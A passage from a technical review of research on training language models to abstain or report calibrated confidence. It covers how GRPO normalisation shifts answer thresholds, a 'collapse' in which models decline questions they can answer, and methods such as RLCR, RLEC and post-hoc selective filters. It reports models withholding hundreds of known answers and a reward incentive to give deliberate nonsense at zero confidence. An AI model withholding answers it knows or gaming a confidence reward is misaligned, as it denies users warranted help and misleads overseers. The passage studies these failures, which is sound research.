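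Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, worked out how this changes the threshold. When a model answers so rarely that a group almost never contains more than one answer, a right answer has an advantage of √(G − 1) and a wrong one has an advantage of −√(G − 1). If the chance of being right is q, the average push towards answering is proportional to

q√(G − 1) − (1 − q)√(G − 1) = (2q − 1)√(G − 1).

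This is zero at q = 0.5, whatever penalty the developer chose. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82, but training encourages the model to answer whenever its chance of being correct is above 0.5, so it makes more errors than intended. A penalty below 1 has the opposite effect. With a penalty of 0.25, the intended threshold is 0.2, but a model that rarely answers would learn to keep declining questions it has a 0.2 to 0.5 chance of getting right.

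The distortion is smaller when the model answers often. Many groups then contain right answers, errors and abstentions, so there are three reward values and the size of the penalty no longer cancels out. Che and colleagues calculate that the push then changes direction at the intended threshold, although its strength is still distorted.

### How training can silence known questions

Che and colleagues also describe a failure they call *collapse*, which can occur without this division. The model drifts towards declining every question, including those it can answer.

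Let s be the model's chance of answering a question rather than abstaining, and let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(s/(1 − s)). Training raises or lowers v. If answering has an expected score of m and abstaining earns 0, the expected reward is s × m. A small change in v changes s by s(1 − s) times as much, so the gradient of the expected reward with respect to v is s(1 − s) × m.

The KL penalty is supposed to stop the model from drifting too far from its original log-odds, v₀. But it also acts on v through s, so its pull contains the same factor. With β as the weight of the penalty, the total push on v is

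s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model gets closer to never answering, the reward for answering a known question and the pull back to the original model both shrink towards zero.

This can do harm because a neural network uses the same parameters for every question. If each question had its own v, training would raise v for known questions, which have a positive m, and lower it for the others, and the model would end up very close to the correct threshold. With shared parameters, if most training questions are too hard to be worth answering, training the model to decline them can also lower v for the easy ones. By the time the model has stopped answering the hard questions, it may rarely answer the easy ones, and training then pushes v back up for them only weakly.

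Collapse in this analysis requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average. The questions must share a *bounded readout*, meaning the model decides whether to answer them using a common confidence signal that can shift the decision only by a limited amount. Abstaining must also be a discrete action the model can choose during training.

An invented example shows why a developer might not notice that a model has stopped answering questions it would probably get right. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4.5 and declining scores 0. The model has a 0.25 chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 0.95 chance on each of another 20. If it answers everything, it can expect 39 right answers and 61 wrong ones, for a score of −235.5. The best policy is to answer only the 20 easy questions, for an expected score of 14.5. A model that goes from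 answering everything to declining everything raises its score to 0, which is 94% of the possible improvement, and its average reward rises throughout.

The test on declined questions would not reveal the problem either, because the silent model would have got 39% of the 100 declined questions right, well below the 82% threshold. To find it, a developer would have to look separately at the questions the model used to get right.

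### The collapse experiment

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with trivia questions chosen to meet the first condition. On 80% of the training questions the model was right between 15% and 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5. Each response had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the model's exact probability of answering. They compared rewards within groups without dividing by the standard deviation, which rules out normalisation as the cause.

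They then measured the model's behaviour on 500 other questions that it could answer reliably. Its median chance of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model had not forgotten the answers. When the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, it was right 94% to 97% of the time on average. Depending on the run, 432 to 461 of the 500 questions passed a strict statistical check that the model's accuracy stayed above the threshold throughout training. The model was therefore withholding hundreds of warranted answers, and lucky guessing cannot explain its accuracy.

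A control experiment shows that the hard questions were responsible for the collapse. Che and colleagues repeated the training with the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, while keeping the KL penalty on them. The median chance of answering the known questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. At the end of training, the gradient from the reward was 0 in the collapsed models and 108 in the control. The gradient from the KL penalty in the collapsed models was below 0.0000000002.

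A single run on the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed, but later recovered. This model was more cautious to begin with. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median chance of answering known questions fell to about 0.0001 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. The median began to recover between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and eventually returned to 1.0. The average reached only 0.65, so the model was still withholding about a third of these answers. In the matching control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0. The theory predicts this kind of late recovery, but a developer could easily stop training before it happened.

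### How far the collapse result extends

All the collapsed models in these experiments came from one family, Qwen2.5, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering every one would not earn a net reward. The choice between two first tokens is also artificial, because an ordinary model can express doubt in many ways and may do so after it has started to reason about the answer. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text.

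Gao and colleagues saw something similar in a different model family. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the 1 / 0 / −1 reward and a batch size of 64, it quickly reached 100% abstention, which they call the "abstention trap". Early in training, most groups of responses that provided a training signal about abstention contained only errors and abstentions. Abstentions scored higher than errors, so the model learned to abstain more. Once every response was an abstention, all the rewards were equal and learning stopped. Training was more stable with larger batches, though accuracy still fell early on.

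Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that a model can keep answering even when answering every problem initially loses points on average. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The model began with 70.1% accuracy, so its break-even penalty, at which answering every problem scores zero on average, was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. At 1.25 times that penalty, it still answered 94% of the problems after training, but at four times the penalty, it stopped answering within 80 steps, even on problems it had always solved. The paper describes training near the break-even point as a race, because the model's answers can improve enough to gain points on average before the penalty makes them too rare to learn from.

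Che and colleagues partly attribute TruthRL's success to its penalty for wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can turn any penalty into an effective penalty of 1, but TruthRL's penalty was already 1, so the threshold for answering did not move. They also think that its training questions, or the documents supplied with them, may have made answering every question earn more reward than refusing. With documents, the untrained Llama got 48.8% of the CRAG test questions right and 43.5% wrong, which is close to break-even, and accuracy training raised its right answers to 60.3%. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also trained Llama with TruthRL's reward without causing runaway refusal, but for only 20 steps on 656 questions.

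TruthRL began declining almost every question when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded its answers with a simple rule-based program. On CRAG, it got 3.6% of the questions wrong and essentially none right, and declined the rest. The researchers say the language model gave a more reliable signal, partly because it could recognise partly correct answers. Rejecting right answers because of their wording could also cause this. If a program rejects 40% of them, a question that the model being trained gets right 80% of the time appears to have a success rate of 48%, so abstaining looks better than answering.

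Other developers may start from less favourable conditions than TruthRL did. At least 33 models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience in 2025. Che and colleagues infer that training these models on similar questions, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, would at first push them towards abstaining. This assumes that each model already declines questions when its confidence is below a sharp threshold, which Che and colleagues acknowledge is the least rigorous part of their argument.

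### Rewards that adapt to the question

Several teams have tried to recover lost answers by changing the reward from question to question. Gao and colleagues' method gives abstention a reward of 1 if none of the sampled responses is right and −1 if any of them is. In its first stage, half the training data uses a plain reward for accuracy. On Natural Questions, Llama then got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, which are 7.8 and 5.2 points higher than with the fixed reward. Qwen's right answers rose by 14.4 points and its wrong answers by 19.1. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores −1, the method is therefore better than the fixed reward for Llama but worse for Qwen.

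Part of the gain comes from a lower threshold for answering. If a model has a 0.25 chance of being right, at least one of seven answers will be right 87% of the time, and the reward then penalises abstention even though the model would usually get the question wrong. The early accuracy training seems to matter more than the adaptive reward. Without the early accuracy training, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to the results of the fixed reward. But when the whole first stage used the accuracy reward, the model stopped abstaining and did not relearn to, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

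Pan and colleagues instead add 1 − 2p to the advantage of an abstention after dividing by the standard deviation, where p is the share of the group's answers that are right. The adjustment is 0 when half the answers are right, so it leaves the threshold at 0.5 but trains the model more strongly to abstain below it and to answer above it. It recovered no right answers overall across a large abstention benchmark, where Llama's accuracy was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a method for models that search for information, sets the abstention reward according to the model's estimated chance of being right and lowers that reward when the model abstains too often across a batch.

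These methods all let the model abstain during training. Che and colleagues instead propose making it answer every question and report its confidence, and leaving the decision to abstain until afterwards.

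## Training a model to state its confidence

A model that has to answer every question during training can't learn to abstain too often. It gives its best answer and a probability that the answer is right, and the operator withholds answers whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. The same model could then serve a pharmacy that withholds every answer below 0.95 and a quiz site that shows everything above 0.3. If the system is too cautious, the operator can lower the threshold without retraining the model. How many right answers a threshold withholds still depends on how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

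### Deriving the reward

The reward for this kind of training is derived from the penalised score. For a user with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and an abstention earns 0. Multiplying all three scores by 1 − t leaves the best decision unchanged and stops the penalty from growing without limit as t approaches 1. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

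Suppose the model states a confidence of c, and the operator shows the answer only if c is above t. A developer who doesn't know which threshold users will want can average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The answer appears only at thresholds below c, so the averages are

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2

wrong answer: ∫₀ᶜ (−t) dt = −c²/2.

Doubling these gives 2c − c² for a right answer, which is the same as 1 − (1 − c)², and −c² for a wrong one. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

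reward = y − (c − y)².

This is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. He, He and colleagues (2026) derive it this way in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, and Wu and colleagues reach the same formula from a slightly different scaling.

At a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.8² = −0.64. If the model has a 0.8 chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.64. Stating 1.0 would lower that to 0.6, and stating 0.5 would lower it to 0.55. In general, if the model states confidence c and has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is 2cp − c², which is highest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. The highest expected reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to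 be right.

### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question and answers it, then analyzes its own uncertainty in writing and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

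The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / calibration error / AUROC | Six other question sets: accuracy / calibration error / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
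| Ordinary | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on HotpotQA and raised it by about two points elsewhere. The ordinary model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so withholding its low-confidence answers would work no better than withholding answers at random.

RLCR improved calibration much more than discrimination. An operator could trust the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA as an estimate of risk. But with an AUROC of 0.69, an operator who allowed very few errors would still lose many right answers, as Yona and colleagues' simulation showed.

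Asking a model to analyse its uncertainty did little without the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinary model the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long.

Results were weaker when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics. RLCR almost matched ordinary training in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but on other subjects the AUROC was only 0.60. Another version began with fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on other subjects, but its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew. No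 threshold can recover answers lost this way, because the model now gets those questions wrong.

### A small model that knows its limits

Wu and colleagues turned to stated confidence after their preliminary experiment with thresholds in the prompt failed. The model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and they attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

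They then used the reward derived above to train Qwen3-4B to answer every mathematics problem and state its confidence. They tested it on BeyondAIME, the same 100 very hard problems on which they had asked much larger models to state their confidence.

Their main measure is the *signal-to-noise gain*. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of right answers given divided by the number of wrong ones. They add up the right answers given at every threshold from 0 to 1, do the same for the wrong ones, and divide the first total by the second. The gain is the natural logarithm of this ratio divided by the ratio when the model answers everything. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets through 80% of the thresholds, so the formula reduces to

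gain = ln(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers).

A gain of 0 means the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The small model reached 0.806, so its average confidence was about 2.2 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones. GPT-5 reached 0.207, a ratio of about 1.2.

The 0.806 comes from a version that states its confidence in each step of a solution and multiplies those numbers. The version that states one number per answer scored 0.802. The table also includes the *critic*, a network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict its reward. The critic's prediction at the end of an answer can serve as a confidence score without the model stating one. The last column, calculated from the reported results, gives right answers minus wrong answers per 100 problems when the operator withholds every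 answer with a confidence below 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, answering everything | AUROC | Gain | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.101 | −25 |
| Qwen3-4B, one confidence per answer | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.802 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B, one confidence per step | 38.5% | 0.88 | 0.806 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 1.202 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.515 | 23 |
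| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.207 | 40 |

GPT-5 was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it solved so many more problems that it would still serve most users better. The comparison between versions of the small model is better evidence about the training. When the model gave one confidence per answer, the 0.5 threshold removed at least 39 errors per 100 problems and lost at most 22 right answers. It lost no more than 0.36 right answers per error removed, compared with 0.65 for withholding answers at random. The model also came close to passing the test on declined questions at every threshold.

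The benefit was much smaller for factual questions. On SimpleQA, which the model was not specially trained on, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. It knew only 5.8% of the answers, so at a threshold of 0.5 it should have withheld nearly everything. Its score at that threshold was −40 per 100 questions, which means it still gave at least 40 wrong answers. Wu and colleagues point out that its calibration error was similar to that of some leading models, but at 0.46 the error was large, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was just as bad. The critic separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.73, but was even more overconfident.

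### Why correctness needs extra weight

Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence would give it a reason to get hard questions wrong. Suppose it has a 0.3 chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and states a confidence of 0.3, its average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, so its expected score is −0.21. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, its error and score are both 0, so it gets a higher score by giving up its chance of a correct answer. Che and colleagues show that this incentive exists for every question the model has less than a 0.5 chance of answering correctly.

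RLCR adds 1 point for a right answer, which removes the incentive to give nonsense with zero confidence. An honest attempt at the same question now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, while nonsense scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the squared error but not for every strictly proper score. It fails for the logarithmic score, another common choice, because that score's penalty has no limit. An honest attempt then has an expected score of about 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so nonsense with zero confidence is again the better choice.

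A weight of 1 is only just enough. If the model states a confidence of 0, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one also earns 0, so training doesn't favour the right answer. The incentive to improve is also weak near zero confidence. When the model states its confidence accurately, raising the chance of being right from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1 and used 2 in their experiments. With a weight of 2, the same improvement adds 0.11, and a right answer with zero confidence earns 1.

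Other teams' results fit this concern, though the teams did not test it by changing the weight. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated RLCR on mathematics and found it 2.0 points less accurate than ordinary training for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points less accurate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) ordered several rewards from those that favour overconfidence to those that favour underconfidence. Towards the underconfident end, accuracy stayed the same or fell, while calibration and discrimination improved at first, then levelled off or got worse.

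### Avoiding collapse

In the same paper, Che and colleagues propose this kind of reward as a fix for collapse. When the model can abstain, the push back towards answering fades as it answers less often. A stated confidence avoids this problem because the push on it is 2(p − c), where c is the confidence the model states and p is its chance of being right. A model that states 0.01 on a question it gets right 95% of the time still receives a push of 1.88, close to the maximum of 2.

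In three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the same mixture of hard and easy questions that had made it collapse. On questions the model could nearly always answer, coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

The repaired model would still withhold about a fifth of the answers it reliably knew. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they obtained the model's confidence. They used a probe, trained along with the model, to calculate it from the model's internal state after it had read the question, rather than asking the model for a number. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, coverage reached 0.98 and accuracy 0.94, so the larger model lost almost none of these answers. Che and colleagues did not test whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

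The reward must also cover the whole range of confidence. One simulation stopped grading the model's stated confidence whenever it was below the threshold the operator would use, because those answers would be withheld anyway. The model's confidence then settled at the threshold, and its decisions were no better, and often worse, than with the full reward. Training can't correct confidence that is too low if it doesn't grade confidence in that range.

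### Making thresholds in the prompt work

Wu and colleagues had failed to train a model to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, but in October 2026 He and colleagues succeeded with a method called RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets). The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is at least, say, 0.7 confident, and otherwise to write "I am not sure". The model itself decides whether to answer, so the operator needs no separate filter.

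They traced the earlier failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the penalty when a group has only two distinct reward values. The threshold affected the reward only through that penalty. In their reproduction of the earlier experiment, most groups had one or two reward values, and groups with all three became rarer as training went on. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 responses didn't help.

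RLEC makes two changes:

1. It subtracts the group's average reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty gives a stronger push.
2. It multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

The second change deals with a problem created by the first. With b = 0 and a threshold of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9, so questions with high thresholds would dominate training. When b reaches 1, the same answers earn 0.1 and lose 0.9. The ratio is unchanged, so answering becomes worthwhile at the same level of confidence. Starting with b = 0 gives the model a strong signal for telling thresholds apart, which it never learned to do when b was fixed at 1. Ending with b = 1 makes training more stable, whereas abstention rates fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0.

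He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight question sets. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ordinary rewards, with TruthRL, or with Wu and colleagues' original method hardly changed as the target rose.

These averages appear to pool all the questions. If so, the model gave about 55 right answers and 26 wrong ones per 100 questions at a target of 0.1, and about 41 right and 10 wrong at 0.9. Raising the target lost about 14 right answers and removed 16 errors, or about 0.85 right answers lost per error removed. Withholding answers at random would have lost about 2.1 per error. The 0.85 ratio is plausible if the withheld answers had between a 0.1 and 0.9 chance of being right, although the final accuracy of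 81% fell short of the 90% target.

The training had little effect on how many questions the models could answer correctly. With the target set to 0, where abstaining gains nothing, the 4-billion-parameter model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. He and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

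RLEC did not collapse even though it allowed abstention during training. One likely reason is that a tenth of its training questions had a target of 0 and many others had low targets, so answering often gained points. Che and colleagues predict collapse only when answering every question loses points on average.

### RLEC or stated confidence

RLEC's advantage over RLCR is mostly greater control over coverage. When He and colleagues compared the 30-billion-parameter versions at the same coverage, the two had similar error rates. RLEC did slightly better with all the questions pooled, but slightly worse with each question set counted equally. However, RLEC could also operate at lower coverage, with fewer errors, than any threshold on RLCR's confidence allowed.

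All the confidence values from their RLCR model were multiples of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.83 would have the same effect as one of 0.87. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* gives a likely reason for such gaps between values.

Reinforcement learning works only with the confidence values a model states during training, as that 2026 paper notes, so a model that always rounds to tenths cannot learn finer distinctions. RLEC responded to changes in the target as small as 0.01. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, raising a low target removed many wrong answers but barely changed the number of right ones.

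Neither method worked well for obscure facts. He and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA Verified and part of AA-Omniscience, averaging the rescaled penalty score over targets from 0 to 0.9. In their main experiments, both methods scored below zero on both sets at both model sizes, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. The models knew only about 5% to 20% of the answers and still guessed too often.

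### What stated confidence measures

All of this assumes that a model's stated confidence estimates whether its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it tracks whether the model will stand by the answer more closely than whether the answer is right. If so, a threshold on stated confidence could withhold right answers that the model is unlikely to stand by.

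In the experiment, eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, first answered questions and rated their confidence without being told what would follow. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran found that the confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

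For comparison, Kumaran used the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question. This probability predicted the choice about as well as it predicted whether the answer was correct. In the four models that did not reason before answering, it also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

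The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything besides evidence about correctness. If a model withheld every answer below some confidence level, its confidence would predict its choices almost perfectly, no matter how well that confidence predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning, what remained still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

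Gemma 4's internal state showed a similar split. Right after the model answered, before it was told it could abstain, a probe could predict whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to option probability changed how often the model abstained.

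Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every test. For the models that reasoned first, stated confidence was a better signal than option probability in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran suggests that training could tie confidence more closely to correctness, but did not test models before and after training with a confidence reward. RLCR's reward is designed to strengthen this link, and the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA shows that it can. But RLCR's developers did not check whether the model's confidence also predicted how readily it committed to an answer.

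### Whether RL-ARC solves the problem

RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, is meant to give stated confidence a firmer basis by having the model report two numbers, its confidence in its reasoning and its confidence in its answer. Its reward is the RLCR reward minus a further penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is 0.4 times the squared difference between the two numbers, which discourages high confidence in an answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. For a wrong answer, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

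They trained the models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects as well. The table gives the results for those other subjects.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B, RLCR | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
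| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC made all three models more accurate and better calibrated, but only Qwen3-8B became better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, withholding answers below a confidence threshold would still do little better than withholding them at random.

Lee and Lee tested whether the better calibration came only from stating lower confidence in general. They shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's confidence scores among its answers, so the scores carried no information about particular questions. On other subjects, the calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20. Most of the advantage over RLCR therefore depended on which answers received which scores, although the AUROC was no higher than RLCR's.

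RL-ARC still doesn't settle the question Kumaran raised, because Lee and Lee did not test whether confidence in the reasoning tracks correctness better than it tracks the model's willingness to commit. Running Kumaran's two-stage experiment on the same model before and after confidence training would test this directly.

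## Leaving the decision to answer to a separate filter

An operator can withhold doubtful answers using the model's stated confidence or another score. In this method, called *selective answering*, a confidence estimator scores every finished answer, and a filter replaces those below a threshold with "I don't know". The withheld answers still exist, so an operator with reference answers can count how many were right without making the model answer again.

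### Four confidence estimators

*Token probability* takes the least compute of the scores. A model gives every token a probability as it writes, and the estimator averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the tokens of the answer. But this score mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model that might write either "Paris" or "It's Paris" gives each a lower probability than if there were only one way to say it, even if it has no uncertainty about the city.

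*P(True)* is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. The estimator shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Larger models judged their answers more accurately, but models tended to find their own answers plausible. Their judgments improved after they saw several other answers they had given to the same question.

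*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times and grouped answers that implied each other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the score is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The filter withholds the answer when the entropy is high. Kalai and colleagues' similar but simpler check abstains when two responses disagree.

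Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time. It can also withhold right answers when it groups answers too strictly. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program put these in separate groups and flagged the correct answer as doubtful.

A *probe*, which reads the model's internal state, can also score a finished answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes on the state at the exact answer tokens and found that models hold more information about their own errors than researchers had recognised. Training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals.

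No estimator is best in every setting. Farquhar and colleagues found that, across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when they trained it on one question set and tested it on another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with newer models, a probe performed well most consistently, though semantic entropy was better in some cases. They trained each probe on questions from the same set as the test questions, which is the easiest case for a probe.

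### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the threshold releases more answers and usually raises the share that are wrong. A *risk-coverage curve* plots that share (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). To draw it, a researcher ranks the answers from highest score to lowest and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on. For the 100 questions in the first section, the risk is 10% at 50% coverage, 29% at 80% and 40% at full coverage. A random score would give a flat line at 40%, while a perfect score would keep the risk at 0 until all 60 right answers had been released.

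The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses it to summarise a score's performance across all thresholds.

A model trained to abstain gives only one point on this graph, because it answers a fixed share of the questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare it with a filter set to answer the same share, so that one fewer wrong answer means one more right answer.

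The operator still has to pick a threshold for questions whose answers nobody has checked. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to do this for any score. The method measures the error rate at each threshold on a set of labelled questions, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target error rate. The error rate on new questions stays below the target with high probability, provided that they resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee doesn't limit how many right answers the filter withholds.

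### Better answers or better choices

At a fixed coverage, training can lower risk either by turning wrong answers into right ones or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with the formula

r = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c.

Here r is the risk at coverage c, and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A, *answering ability*, is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. D, *distinguishing ability*, is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong.

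Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a filter withholds 50 answers, of which 35 are wrong. Then r₀ = 0.4, c = 0.5, A = 0 and D = 0.7, so the risk is 0.8 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.1, or 5 errors in 50 answers. Suppose instead that abstention training leaves 50 questions unanswered, 35 of which the original model got wrong, and also corrects 2 of the 5 remaining errors. Then A = 2/50 = 0.04 and the risk falls to 6%. The trained model looks better at abstaining, but the whole improvement comes from the 2 corrected answers.

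This is close to what happened with TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method with the 1 / 0 / −1 reward. Zhang and colleagues compared it with filters, starting from the same three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and testing on three sets of factual questions. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and question set. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

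| Method | Withheld answers that were originally wrong | Right answers withheld per wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, token probability | 59.47% | 0.68 |
| Filter, P(True) | 74.84% | 0.34 |
| Filter, semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0.18 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 0.19 |

TruthRL was no better than the semantic entropy filter at choosing which answers to withhold. Its remaining lead came from better answers, with A averaging 5.07%. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 727 of every 1,000 questions under both methods, but 161 of those answers were wrong with the filter and 118 with TruthRL. TruthRL withheld about 2 fewer errors than the filter but corrected a net 45 answers.

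About one in six of the withheld answers was right, whether the filter or TruthRL decided what to withhold. The true share may be somewhat higher because the grading was strict. A human check of 300 outputs found that the grading model had failed to credit 25 right answers and had wrongly credited only one response.

A filter with a weak score withholds more correct answers when the model already gets most questions right. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 81% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before any training. When the filters let through answers to 90% of questions, the same share that TruthRL answered, about two thirds of the answers that the token-probability filter withheld were right, compared with 28% for the semantic-entropy filter.

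### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If TruthRL's advantage comes from its answers, a developer could train a model only to answer well and use a separate filter to decide when it should abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this *Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select*, or TAPS. They train the model with a right-or-wrong reward, then use a probe to score its answers.

The paper compares TAPS with TruthRL at three abstention rewards; R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples marked sure or unsure; and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The table gives average risk at each method's own coverage. The TruthRL row averages its results across the three rewards.

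| Abstention method | Its own risk | Probe filter on the original model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
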